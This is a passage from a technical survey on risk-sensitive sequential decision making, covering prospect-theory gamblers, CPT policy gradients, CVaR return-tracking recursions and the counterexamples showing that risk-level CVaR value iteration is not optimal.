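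If a is below δ for losses, the agent prefers the opposite kind of plan. It hardly minds an enormous loss that is sufficiently rare, so it would accept one in exchange for a small but likely gain. If a is larger for gains than for losses, the agent would like to let both limits grow together. Of these three conditions, only the one for loss-exit plans holds for most of the seven sets of experimental estimates that He and colleagues collected.

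The infinite values depend on how people weight probabilities far smaller than any experiment has tested. They are also sensitive to the parameter estimates. With a = 0.67 and λ = 1.955 from the later meta-analyses, and δ = 0.65, the condition for a loss-exit plan still holds, but planning to leave at −1 or N is better than staying out only if N exceeds roughly 10^14 stakes.

A best plan can exist when none of the three conditions holds. To find it exactly, He and colleagues replace the usual weighting function with w(p) = p^δ, which also overweights rare large outcomes. In their example, a is 0.5 for gains and 0.9 for losses, δ is 0.52 and λ is 2.25. The best distribution gives a 0.885 probability of losing 1 and spreads the remaining probability over gains of every size.

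At least two plans produce this distribution. In one, the agent leaves when it is 1 behind and decides at random whether to leave whenever it is ahead. Each time it is 1 ahead, for example, it leaves with a probability of about 0.057. The other plan is a version of the Azéma–Yor rule. As *Two explicit Skorokhod embeddings for simple symmetric random walk* (2017) explains, the agent sets a new stopping threshold whenever its winnings reach a new maximum, and leaves if they fall to that threshold. Under this rule, the agent in the example cannot leave with a gain until its winnings have reached 7 and fallen back to 1. The agent behaves very differently under the two plans, but both have the same CPT value.

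A naive agent with these preferences also plans to leave when 1 behind. Once it is 1 behind, however, its new best plan is to leave when 2 behind, with probability 0.92, or with a gain. He and colleagues calculate that the agent keeps postponing its exit by one step in this way down to a loss of 5. They prove that if δ is smaller for gains than for losses, a naive agent has a positive probability of continuing at every level of loss. Ebert and Strack reached a similar conclusion by letting the agent construct arbitrarily small bets. Here the stake is fixed at 1, and very large prizes make continuing attractive.

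### Unfavourable odds

Real casinos offer bets that lose money on average. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, extend the method to bets that win with a probability p below 1/2. The average of a gambler's winnings S then falls below zero, but the average of ρ^S, where ρ = (1 − p)/p, stays at 1 from one round to the next. The best distribution of S, if it exists, must satisfy this condition instead of averaging zero, and an Azéma–Yor rule with private coins can produce it.

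Even slightly unfavourable odds make most of the infinite CPT values finite. In a fair casino, an agent that leaves at −1 or 1,000 reaches 1,000 about once in 1,000 attempts. At p = 0.49, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. More generally, under unfavourable odds the probability of a large gain falls exponentially with its size, which is too fast for overweighting to offset. Hu and Zhou prove that the best CPT value is finite for Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, but their proof does not cover Prelec's, a popular alternative.

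Their main example has a = 0.6 for gains and 0.8 for losses, with w(p) = p^0.7 and λ = 1.05.

| Chance of winning each bet | Best CPT value | Chance of leaving after winning the first bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0632 | 27% |
| 0.49 | 0.0060 | 58% |
| 0.33 | 0 (does not enter) | – |

At p = 0.49, the agent stays for 5.3 rounds on average. It also tolerates a smaller fall from its peak than in the fair game. After five straight wins, it leaves by the time its winnings have dropped to 3, whereas there it would continue at 3.

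Hu and Zhou also report that an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters stays out if p is below 0.3563. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem that an agent always enters if δ is smaller for gains than for losses. With power weighting and p = 1/3, a plan to take one bet with a probability of 1 in 10 million has a tiny but positive CPT value. The threshold makes sense only if one ignores such plans, which is probably reasonable when studying actual gambling.

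### From casinos to reinforcement learning

The casino is an unusually simple decision process because the agent can only stop or continue, it knows the odds, and its winnings change by 1 at a time. A general MDP has no comparably simple list of reachable distributions, and a learning agent may not know the transition probabilities. Methods for this setting therefore adjust a policy directly, but they still evaluate it by the distribution of the whole return.

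The earlier argument about coins and memory also applies here. For any policy that uses the full history, we can construct a new policy that uses only the state, time and accumulated reward. For each combination of these, the new policy chooses each action as often as the old one does across all the histories that lead to that combination. Because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the new policy reaches every such combination with the same probability as the old one. It therefore has the same distribution of returns, which is why Lepel and Barakat's earlier result about accumulated reward holds for every objective that depends only on that distribution. They also proved that an optimal CPT policy may have to randomise, which is never necessary under expected utility with the same memory.

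Prashanth and colleagues made the first attempt to combine CPT with reinforcement learning in 2016. Their method estimates a policy's CPT value by running the policy many times, sorting the returns and giving each one its CPT decision weight. It then changes all the policy's parameters at random, estimates how the CPT value changes, and moves the parameters in the direction that seems to improve it. The method works for any random outcome that can be simulated, but it doesn't use information about which actions led to which returns. The number of runs it needs grows with the number of parameters, which is a serious drawback for neural networks.

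### The CPT policy gradient

Lepel and Barakat use the information about actions. Let J(θ) be the CPT value of a policy π with parameters θ. They show that its gradient, the direction in which J increases fastest, is

∇J(θ) = E[ φ(R) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

Here R is the return of one run, and aₜ is the action taken at time t after history hₜ. The sum is the change in θ that would make the actions in that run more likely. The factor φ(R) determines how strongly to encourage them:

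φ(v) = ∫ w₊′(P(u₊(R′) > z)) dz − ∫ w₋′(P(u₋(R′) > z)) dz.

The first integral runs from 0 to u₊(v), the value of the gain, and the second from 0 to u₋(v), the size of the value of the loss. R′ is the return of another run under the same policy, and w′ is the slope of the weighting function w. The formula divides a gain into thin slices and multiplies each slice by the slope of w at the current probability of exceeding it. It does the same for losses and subtracts the result. For expected return, all the slopes are 1 and φ(R) is R, so the formula becomes the standard policy gradient.

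The credit for a return therefore depends on the policy's other possible returns. In the two-stage example with a linear value function and δ = 0.65, the credit changes with the probability of tossing again after tails.

| Current probability of tossing again | Credit for 4 | Credit for 10 | Average credit for a toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.61 | 8.37 | 4.19 |
| 0.9 | 3.27 | 7.66 | 3.83 |

A return of 0 gets no credit. At a probability of 0.5, taking the 4 gets more credit than tossing, so training makes tossing less likely. At 0.9, tossing gets more credit, so training makes it more likely.

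To estimate φ, the algorithm simulates a second batch of runs under the current policy and sorts their returns. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

### What the training guarantees

Lepel and Barakat prove that the parameters converge to the set of stationary points, where the gradient is zero, if the step sizes are suitable, the batches keep growing and some technical conditions hold. The number of runs needed to get the gradient's size below ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. The policy at a stationary point may not be the best one, or even a good one.

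The two-stage example already has this problem. The best policy is to take the 4, which is worth 6.63. But if the initial policy tosses again with a probability above about 0.65, following the exact gradient leads towards always tossing, which is worth 5.99. Small changes to that policy lower its value, so training never reaches the better one. More simulation would not help, though starting from several different policies might.

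The proofs also require the slope of w to change at a limited rate. Tversky and Kahneman's function fails this condition because it becomes infinitely steep at 0 and 1. Lepel and Barakat suggest cutting a small piece off each end of the function and rescaling the rest. This is harmless for ordinary gambles, but it changes how the agent treats very rare outcomes, the ones that attract it to long-shot plans in the casino.

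Their simplest experiment offers a choice between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0, and then the same choice with the signs reversed. The CPT agent has a = 0.6 and λ = 2.5. In five training runs for each choice, it learned to take the sure gain and to gamble on the loss. An agent trained on expected return gambled for the gain, and one trained with a concave exponential utility avoided the gamble in both choices. This shows that the algorithm can learn the pattern prospect theory predicts, but each problem has only one decision, so the experiment does not test planning over time.

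A second experiment compared the gradient method with the 2016 algorithm on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9. Over ten runs for each size, the gradient method performed better on the larger grids. In a third experiment, agents trained to trade Bitcoin had higher CPT returns when the reference point was lower. This is nearly true by definition, because more of the same returns count as gains when the reference point is lower.

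In their simulations, Lepel and Barakat gave the neural networks at most one previous state as memory. That was enough for decent performance, but their theorem guarantees an optimal policy only among policies that can use the accumulated reward, which may not be possible to infer from one earlier state.

### Why the result is still a committed policy

Both the casino method and the learning algorithms maximise the CPT value calculated at the start of the game, so they produce precommitted policies. If the agent in the two-stage example were retrained in the same way after tails, with that point as the new start, it would learn to toss. An engineer who wants the original plan must therefore keep the trained policy fixed during a run, or evaluate any changes to it from the original starting point.

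The theorem about accumulated reward guarantees that a policy with limited memory can do as well as any other, but a backward recursion still cannot find that policy, because the best plan for tails depends on what heads would have paid. Some CPT learning algorithms use a backward recursion, but they optimise a different, step-by-step objective, which a later section covers.

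## Is CVaR consistent, and what does tracking the return repair?

CVaR agents are dynamically inconsistent too. Suppose an agent evaluates the two-stage example by CVaR at α = 0.5. If it plans to toss again after tails, it gets 0 with probability 1/4 and 10 with probability 3/4. The worst half of these outcomes is an equal mix of 0 and 10, so the CVaR is 5. If it plans to take the 4, it gets 4 or 10 with equal probability, and the CVaR is 4. The agent therefore plans to toss again. But after tails, another toss has a CVaR of 0, so the agent takes the sure 4. The CPT agent with δ = 0.65 switched in the opposite direction, from the sure payment to the toss.

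The reversal happens because the agent averages over a different part of the tails branch at each point. At the start, the worst half of outcomes is the whole tails branch, since nothing pays more than the 10 from heads, and a toss averages 5 over that branch. After tails, the agent averages over only the worst half of the branch. The same reversal occurs at every α between about 0.42 and 0.83. Below that range the agent takes the 4 both times, and above it the agent tosses both times.

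As under CPT, the plan for tails depends on what heads would have paid. If heads paid 6, tossing again would score 3 at the start and taking the 4 would score 4, so the agent would plan to take the 4.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with a rarer bad outcome. With probability 0.9, the agent receives 2. Otherwise it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 at the start, while planning to take the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0. If the agent reaches the choice, the gamble's CVaR at the same α is −2, so the agent takes the sure 0 instead.

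Some learning algorithms behave like this agent because they estimate the distribution of future returns and apply CVaR to it with the same level at every step. Lim and Malik (2022) showed that such methods can learn a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*.

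Gagne and Dayan also fitted this kind of CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage learning task. For about 40% of them, the model fit better than one based on expected value. The task is too simple to show whether people abandon CVaR plans, so it is not a test comparable to Heimer and colleagues' experiments on CPT.

### From a threshold to a recursion

For CVaR, return tracking does restore the Bellman recursion. The derivation starts from the earlier formula for CVaR as a maximum over thresholds b, which is due to Rockafellar and Uryasev. The agent also maximises over policies, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter. The best CVaR is therefore

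max over b of { b − (1/α) × min over policies of E[max(b − X, 0)] }.

With b fixed, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. This is the same as maximising the expected value of a utility that rises one for one with the return up to b and is flat above it. Expected utility satisfies independence, so the agent can work backwards once its state includes the accumulated return or, equivalently, the remaining distance to b.

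Bäuerle and Ott (2011) turned this into an algorithm in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. They wrote it for costs. For rewards without discounting, it has four steps:

1. At the end of the process, set the shortfall D(s, b) to b if the remaining distance b is positive, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Work backwards with D(s, b) = the minimum over actions of Σ P(next state | s, action) × D(next state, b − reward), and record the best action for each pair of state and distance.
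3. At the initial state, find the threshold b that maximises b − D(initial state, b)/α.
4. Start with this threshold, subtract each reward as it arrives, and take the recorded action for the current state and remaining distance.

With discounting, we also divide the remaining distance by the discount factor after each step and multiply the next shortfall by the same factor. Bäuerle and Ott proved that, under mild conditions, the resulting policy is optimal among all history-dependent policies. It can be deterministic, whereas optimising CPT sometimes requires a randomised policy.

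### The two-stage example again

After tails, taking the 4 leaves a shortfall of b − 4 if b is above 4, and none otherwise. Tossing again leaves an expected shortfall of b/2 if b is at most 10, and b − 5 if it is higher. Taking the 4 therefore gives the smaller shortfall when b is below 8, and tossing again does when b is above 8. Adding the heads branch and applying the formula gives each threshold's score.

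| Threshold b | Best action after tails | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Take 4 | b |
| 4 to 8 | Take 4 | 4 |
| 8 to 10 | Toss again | b/2 |
| Above 10 | Toss again | 15 − b |

The maximum is 5, at b = 10, where the recorded action is to toss again. This agrees with the direct comparison of the two plans.

The score rises to 4, stays flat until b = 8, and then rises again. A search that starts at a low threshold and stops when the score stops improving would end on the plateau and return the wrong plan. For any single policy, the score is a concave function of b, so it can be flat only at its maximum. But the best score over all policies need not be concave, because different policies can be best at different values of b. Bäuerle and Ott found the same problem in a numerical example, and pointed out that the score can change by at most (1 + α)/α per unit of b. The best score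 on a fine enough grid of thresholds is therefore close to the true maximum.

The search is simpler when there are finitely many possible returns, because the best threshold for each policy is always one of its possible returns. Here we only need to test 0, 4 and 10. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, uses the same fact to show that if all rewards are multiples of some unit, only multiples of that unit need testing.

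### The threshold must be kept

An agent that follows the algorithm enters the game with b = 10. Tails pays nothing, so the remaining distance is still 10. Taking the 4 would leave a shortfall of 6, and tossing would leave an average shortfall of 5, so the agent tosses as planned.

The agent sticks to its plan because it keeps the threshold it chose at the start. As under CPT, tracking the accumulated return alone would not prevent a reversal. If the agent applies CVaR at level 0.5 afresh after tails, it repeats the search over b, and the best threshold is now 4. The sure payment has no shortfall relative to this new threshold, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the payment.

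Bäuerle and Ott suggest that an agent could describe its attitude to risk by specifying b instead of α. It would then maximise expected utility with a fixed utility function and have no reason to depart from its plan. This achieves consistency by changing what the agent wants. An agent that wants the best average over the worst half of outcomes has specified α, and the b that achieves it depends on the game. If heads paid 6 instead of 10, for example, a threshold of 4 would be optimal at the same α. For an agent whose objective is CVaR at a given level, return tracking is therefore a way to compute and carry out a precommitted policy, but the agent's later preferences, if it consults them, still conflict with the plan.

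The repair does make commitment much easier to carry out. Machina's agent has to keep the whole original gamble in its calculation, but a committed CVaR agent needs only the remaining distance to b, a single number that captures everything about the past and about unrealised outcomes that still matters. One can also describe this plan as a change in α, here from 0.5 to 1 after tails, but the next section shows that building a recursion on that description is risky.

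### How a committed CVaR agent behaves

For a fixed threshold b, the agent's attitude to risk depends on how far it is from the threshold. If it is certain to end below b whatever it does, every extra unit of reward reduces the shortfall by one, so it maximises expected return. If it is certain to end above b, the shortfall is zero for every action and it is indifferent. In between, its concave utility function makes it cautious, so it never accepts a gamble that averages less than a sure alternative.

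Barberis's casino cannot make a CVaR agent with α below 1 inconsistent, because the agent never enters. CVaR is never higher than the expected return, and equals it only if α = 1 or the return is certain. Every plan in a fair casino has an expected return of 0, so any plan that involves betting has a negative CVaR, however many rounds there are. The chance of a large win, which attracts the CPT agent, lies in the part of the distribution that CVaR ignores. A CVaR agent can be inconsistent in a casino only if the bets are favourable.

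Suppose a casino lets an agent make at most two bets of 1, each won with probability 0.8, and α = 0.3. A single bet has a CVaR of −0.33, because a loss fills two thirds of the worst 30% of outcomes. The best plan for two rounds is to leave after a win and play again after a loss. The total return is then 1 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.16 and −2 with probability 0.04, which gives a CVaR of 0.067. The best threshold is 1. After a win, the agent has reached the threshold and gains nothing by playing on. After a loss, it is 2 short of the threshold and one more win can't close the gap, so it is risk-neutral and takes the favourable bet.

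A naive CVaR agent enters with this plan but replans after a loss. With one round left, it faces a single bet worth −0.33, so it leaves. Judged from the start, this behavior has a CVaR of −0.33, which is worse than staying out. A sophisticated agent foresees this and stays out. In Barberis's terms, the naive CVaR agent has a gain-exit plan but gives up too early when losing, the opposite of the typical naive CPT agent.

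Bäuerle and Ott computed committed policies for a larger game with the same odds. The gambler starts with 5 and plays five rounds, betting any whole-number amount up to the current capital in each. They simulated each policy 100,000 times to estimate the CVaR of the final capital.

| CVaR level α | Best policy for that level | Always bet everything | Never bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.877 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 5 |
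| 0.508 | 12.3 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.124 | 5.7 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.025 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At α = 0.877, the best policy is to bet everything every time, so the gambler ends with either 0 or 160. As α falls, the range of final capital narrows, and at 0.025 the gambler never bets.

In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent that must walk past a lava pit to reach a goal. The committed CVaR agent took a riskier route at first and stayed further from the pit near the end. They call this the inverse of the "house money" effect, in which people take more risk after good luck. The agent in the two-round casino follows the same pattern, gambling after a loss and stopping after a win. Gagne and Dayan computed their policies by tracking a risk level, so the routes may not be exactly optimal.

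Indifference above the threshold can lead the agent to pass up reward for no benefit. Suppose that in the two-stage example, tails pays 12 before the agent chooses. The worst half of outcomes is then the 10 from heads, and the best threshold is 10. After tails the agent's return already exceeds the threshold, so its CVaR is 10 whether it takes the 4, tosses again or refuses both. Bäuerle and Ott have a similar example, in which one of two equally good plans incurs a cost for no benefit. An engineer can avoid such waste by breaking ties in favour of the higher expected return, which leaves the CVaR unchanged.

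### What the extra variable costs

The remaining distance is continuous, so tracking it gives even a small MDP infinitely many states. Hau and colleagues confirm that this method is correct but report that many researchers have considered it inefficient for this reason. With a deadline and finitely many possible rewards, only finitely many distances can occur, though their number may grow quickly.

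Without a deadline, the problem can be much harder. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) considers processes that run until they reach a goal. If rewards are never negative, one can compute the best CVaR in exponential time. If rewards can have either sign, an exact method would also solve the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. No general algorithm for that problem was known at the time. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) proves a related result for deciding whether all the terms of such a sequence are non-negative. These results concern exact answers, while practical methods compute approximations.

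Muni and colleagues identified two further problems with the 2011 recursion. The recursion gives the agent no feedback until the end, when the shortfall is known. In discounted problems without a deadline, it also has a false solution in which every shortfall is zero. A computation that starts from zero, as programmers often choose to do, stays there and ranks all policies equally. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee rules out this solution by allowing only functions of a particular shape, which is difficult to enforce with a neural network.

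Muni and colleagues solve both problems by crediting each reward with the reduction in shortfall it brings:

credit = max(b, 0) − max(b − reward, 0).

If the remaining distance is 4 and a reward of 10 arrives, the credit is 4, since the other 6 lies above the threshold. Without discounting, and with a positive initial threshold, the credits add up to that threshold minus the final shortfall, so maximising their expected sum gives the same policy as before. With discounting, the new recursion has a unique bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) uses the same technique for a broader class of static risk measures.

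The distance is continuous, so Muni and colleagues round it to a grid. Always rounding in one direction gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and always rounding in the other gives an upper bound. A single computation covers all values of α, because α is used only in the final search for b. The extra variable also requires no extra data, because an agent that observes one transition and its reward can calculate how every possible distance would have changed and update them all.

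They tested this on a map where each step costs 1 and entering a crater costs 10. With 5,000 grid points, the agent switched from a short route near the craters to a longer, safer one when α fell to around 0.5 to 0.6. The policies learned from experience were much the same as those computed from the known probabilities, except for α near the switch.

The guaranteed accuracy is worse than such results suggest, because rounding errors accumulate over the steps and the formula divides them by α. In Chen's bound for a process with H steps, a grid spacing of η can lower CVaR by up to Hη/α per run. With ten steps, α = 0.05 and returns between 0 and 1, a spacing of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.2. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require about 20,000 grid points.

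### Learning from limited data

A small α also slows learning, because fewer runs give information about the worst outcomes. Chen analysed a 2023 algorithm that learns the transition probabilities by acting, and measured how far its CVaR falls short of the best possible in each of K runs. With S states and A actions, the total shortfall grows roughly as √(SAK/α). The average shortfall per run therefore drops below ε after about SA/(αε²) runs, so learning with α = 0.05 takes about 20 times as many runs as learning to maximise expected return. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

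Earlier work had proved this rate only when returns have a continuous distribution with no gaps, which excludes most games with fixed prizes. Chen removed this condition by using the way the algorithm chooses its threshold b. With non-negative rewards, a threshold of 0 always scores 0, so the chosen threshold must score at least 0. Its estimated average shortfall is then at most αb, and a shortfall that lies between 0 and 1 and has a small average cannot vary much. However, Chen's rate describes very long training. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, other terms in the bound matter until about 1.6 billion runs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

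Chávez and Li assume instead that the learner can sample any transition at will. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows as 1/α² for CVaR and as the fourth power of the number of stages. It depends more steeply on α than Chen's does, but their analysis covers many risk measures, not only CVaR.

An agent may also have to learn from existing records alone. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithms for this setting with guarantees that cover a general class of static objectives, including CVaR. The records contain only states, actions and rewards, so the algorithms add the remaining distance themselves. They lower their estimates for actions the data cover poorly, and their guarantees weaken if the situations the best policy would reach are rare in the records.

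Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a learner that never sees rewards and infers them from human comparisons between runs, where an adversary has reversed some of the comparisons. Their bound on the total loss has one term for ordinary learning, which grows as 1/√α, and another for the reversed comparisons, which grows as 1/α. CVaR can give a run in the worst fraction up to 1/α times its ordinary weight, so reversed comparisons are especially harmful at low α.

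Policy gradients can avoid the extra variable, but they have other problems. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) explains that the standard CVaR gradient learns only from the worst runs, so at α = 0.05 it discards 95% of all runs. Greenberg and colleagues call this neglect of good runs "blindness to success". Muni and colleagues add that most CVaR policy gradient methods consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, which may exclude the best policy.

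A neural network can instead take the tracked return as an input, without a grid. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained such an agent on the video game Pong, and it could aim for different final scores when they changed only the starting value of that input. They trained it on expected utilities, and CVaR becomes the same kind of problem once b is fixed.

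## Why does tracking a risk level fail?

After tails in the two-stage example, the committed CVaR agent acts as if its α had risen from 0.5 to 1. This suggests another way to restore the Bellman recursion, which is to add the risk level to the state and update it after every step. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while an accumulated return may be unbounded, so the same grid of risk levels could serve for any problem. But this method can fail to find the best CVaR policy no matter how fine the grid is, although many researchers believed for several years that a fine enough grid would be sufficient.

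### Splitting CVaR among the next states

The method starts from a correct formula, which Pflug and Pichler circulated in 2012 and published in 2016. It builds on the earlier description of CVaR as the lowest expected return an adversary can cause by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. Suppose the next state is s with probability p(s), and the adversary multiplies this probability by m(s). Then

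CVaR at level α of X = the minimum over m of Σ p(s) × m(s) × [CVaR at level α·m(s) of X, given s].

Each multiplier must lie between 0 and 1/α, and the new probabilities must add up to 1.

Hau and colleagues give a short proof that splits the adversary's choice in two. The adversary first decides how much weight to give each next state, then how to distribute that weight among the outcomes that follow. If it has multiplied the probability of s by m(s), it can multiply the probabilities of the outcomes after s by at most a further 1/(α·m(s)). The lowest average it can then cause is, by definition, the CVaR at level α·m(s).

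The adjusted level is the share of a branch's outcomes that belong to the worst fraction α overall. In the two-stage example with α = 0.5 and a plan to toss again, the level is 1 after tails and 0 after heads, and the formula gives a CVaR of 5, as before.

### The value iteration of Chow and colleagues

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this formula into an algorithm for choosing actions. They wrote it for costs. For rewards, with y as the current risk level and γ as the discount factor, their recursion is

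V(s, y) = the maximum over actions of { reward + γ × the minimum over m of Σ P(next state | s, action) × m(next state) × V(next state, y·m(next state)) }.

The agent starts with risk level y = α. After each step, it multiplies y by the adversary's multiplier for the state it has reached, then takes the action recorded for that state and the new level.

Repeated updates converge to a unique solution. Chow and colleagues claimed that this solution is the best possible CVaR for every state and level, and that the recorded actions form an optimal policy. Because the level is continuous, they computed y × V(s, y) at selected levels and interpolated linearly between them. Their error bound shrinks as the selected levels get closer together.

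They tested the method on a map with 3,312 states and 80 obstacles, using 21 levels. The vehicle moved in a random direction 5% of the time. They then shifted the obstacles slightly and ran each policy 400 times. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times, while the policy for α = 0.11 failed 5 times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's average cost was 18.9, against 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy. This suggests that the method can produce usefully cautious behaviour. But they did not compare the cautious policy with the best CVaR policy, so the test could not show whether the optimality claim was true.

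### The faulty exchange

The claim is false because the recursion reverses the order in which the agent and the adversary choose. The best CVaR is a maximum over policies of a minimum over reweightings, so the agent fixes a policy before the adversary picks the worst reweighting for it. In the recursion, the adversary fixes a reweighting first and the agent then chooses the best action for it in each next state, which gives a minimum over reweightings of a maximum over actions.

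The second quantity is never lower than the first, because an agent that moves after the adversary can adapt to what the adversary did. The two are equal only if the problem has a saddle point. In the last line of an induction, Chow and colleagues move the choice of policy from inside the adversary's problem to outside it, assuming without proof that the two quantities are equal.

In the original two-stage example with α = 0.5, the exchange doesn't change the value, and both orders give 5. If heads pays 6 instead of 10, however, the recursion gives 4.33, which no policy achieves. The best plan is to take the 4 after tails, which has a CVaR of 4.

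### The counterexample

Hau and colleagues found a similar failure in a problem with a single decision and α = 0.5. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

With these numbers, the adversary can give state 1 any probability q from 0 to 1, and q is also the adjusted risk level in that state. The table shows the weighted average in the decomposition for some values of q.

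| Probability q that the adversary gives state 1 | Gamble | Sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all q | −14 | 0 | 4 |

A policy's CVaR is the lowest value in its column, so the gamble has a CVaR of −14 and the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0. The recursion instead picks the better action for each q and then takes the lowest of the resulting values, which is 4.

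To achieve 4, the agent would have to take the sure 0 when q is below 0.6 and gamble when q is above 0.6. But q is used only to calculate CVaR. The agent can't infer it from anything that happens in the game, so it must choose one action for state 1. Randomising between the two actions doesn't help, because the CVaR of a mixture is never higher than that of its better component. A finer grid doesn't help either, because it would only bring the computed value closer to 4, which the agent can't achieve.

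At q = 0.6, both actions have a CVaR of 0 in state 1, so the agent might still pick the right one by luck. Hau and colleagues constructed a second example in which the agent can't pick the right action. State 2 now pays 200, and state 1 offers a sure 0, a moderate gamble with an even chance of −100 or 400, and a more extreme gamble. At α = 0.5, the moderate gamble is best, with a CVaR of 50. The recursion computes a value of 100 and selects either the sure 0 or the extreme gamble, but the true CVaR of each is 0. Hau and colleagues show that larger rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that such failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

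### What survives

The decomposition still correctly evaluates any fixed policy that ignores the tracked risk level, because evaluating such a policy involves only the adversary's minimum, with no maximum to exchange with it. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed for so long.

The error also does not affect return tracking, which exchanges two maximisations, one over thresholds and one over policies, whose order doesn't matter. For the same reason, value at risk, the return at the edge of the worst fraction, can even be optimised by tracking a risk level. To guarantee a return of at least z except with probability α, the agent can divide this permitted failure probability among the next states. The guarantee for the whole policy is then the lowest of the guarantees in those states. The agent maximises this lowest guarantee over both divisions and policies, so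 it can again do the two maximisations in either order.

Hau and colleagues also corrected an earlier algorithm of this kind, published by Li and colleagues in 2022. The error came from confusing two definitions of value at risk, which differ when the edge of the worst fraction falls in a gap between outcomes. For example, if a fair coin pays 1 or 0, the value at risk at level 0.5 is 1 under one definition and 0 under the other.

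Entropic value at risk is related to CVaR, but it uses the relative entropy between the old and new probabilities to limit how far the adversary can change them. Ni and Lai proposed a risk-level recursion for it in 2022, but Hau and colleagues showed that this recursion can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. They found a correct formula for evaluating policies, but it too fails when used to optimise them.

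### Why the recursion overrates some policies

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the recursion evaluates policies whose actions depend on the tracked level. They define the evaluation gap as the value the recursion assigns to such a policy minus the policy's true CVaR. The gap is never negative, so the recursion can overrate a policy but never underrate it.

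They prove that the gap is zero exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point of every possible history so that three conditions hold for some worst-case reweighting of whole histories:

- The level starts at α and ends at α times the multiplier that the reweighting gives the whole history.
- At each step, the average of the next levels, weighted by their ordinary probabilities, equals the current level.
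- At each assigned level, the policy prescribes the action that the agent actually took in that history.

In the second example, the recursion's policy takes the sure 0 in state 1 at levels up to 0.5 and the extreme gamble at higher levels. The recursion leaves the two states equally likely, so the level in state 1 is 0.5 and the agent takes the sure 0. Averaging 0 and 200 gives the recursion's value of 100.

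But the worst half of this policy's outcomes is state 1, where it always gets 0. The true adversary would therefore put all the weight on state 1, so the first two conditions require a level of 1 there. The policy takes the sure 0 only at levels of at most 0.5, so the third condition requires such a level in state 1, and no assignment of levels can satisfy all three conditions.

The recursion misses this worst case because it is calculated as if the agent would switch to the extreme gamble, which has a high average, when the adversary puts all the weight on state 1. The adversary therefore avoids that weighting, even though the agent never actually switches.

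Godbout and Durand also give a policy without a gap in the same problem. It takes the moderate gamble at levels of 0.5 or more and the sure 0 below that. This is the best policy for α = 0.5, and the recursion correctly values it at 50, but it isn't selected, only because the recursion values the inferior policy at 100. When some values are too high, maximising tends to select the policies with the largest overestimates.

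Policies that ignore the risk level have no gap, because they satisfy the third condition at any level.

### No single policy for every starting level

Chow and colleagues claimed that one computation would give the best policy for every starting level α. Godbout and Durand use the same three-action problem to prove that no algorithm can always do this if the policy depends only on the state and the tracked level.

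| Starting level α | Best action in state 1 | Adjusted level in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Sure 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | Moderate gamble | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Extreme gamble | 0.5 |

The agent reaches state 1 with the same level in all three cases but needs a different action in each, so the tracked level is not enough to determine the right action.

Godbout and Durand conclude that engineers should train a separate policy for each α they care about, and say that return tracking already requires this. That comparison seems too harsh on return tracking, which uses one table of actions for every α and changes only the starting threshold. The remaining distance to the threshold can differ between cases that have the same risk level.

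### Algorithms that relied on the claim

Hau and colleagues list several later works that used the faulty recursion or made similar optimality claims. Stanko and Macek (2019) proposed a faster version, and Rigter and colleagues (2021) extended it without proof to agents that are uncertain about the transition probabilities. Ding and Feinberg (2022, 2023) implicitly assumed the same exchange in their optimality results. Chapman and colleagues (2019) used the method to analyse the safety of systems with random dynamics, although they hinted that the exchange might not hold. Jin and colleagues (2019) applied it to motion planning for automated cars among human drivers.

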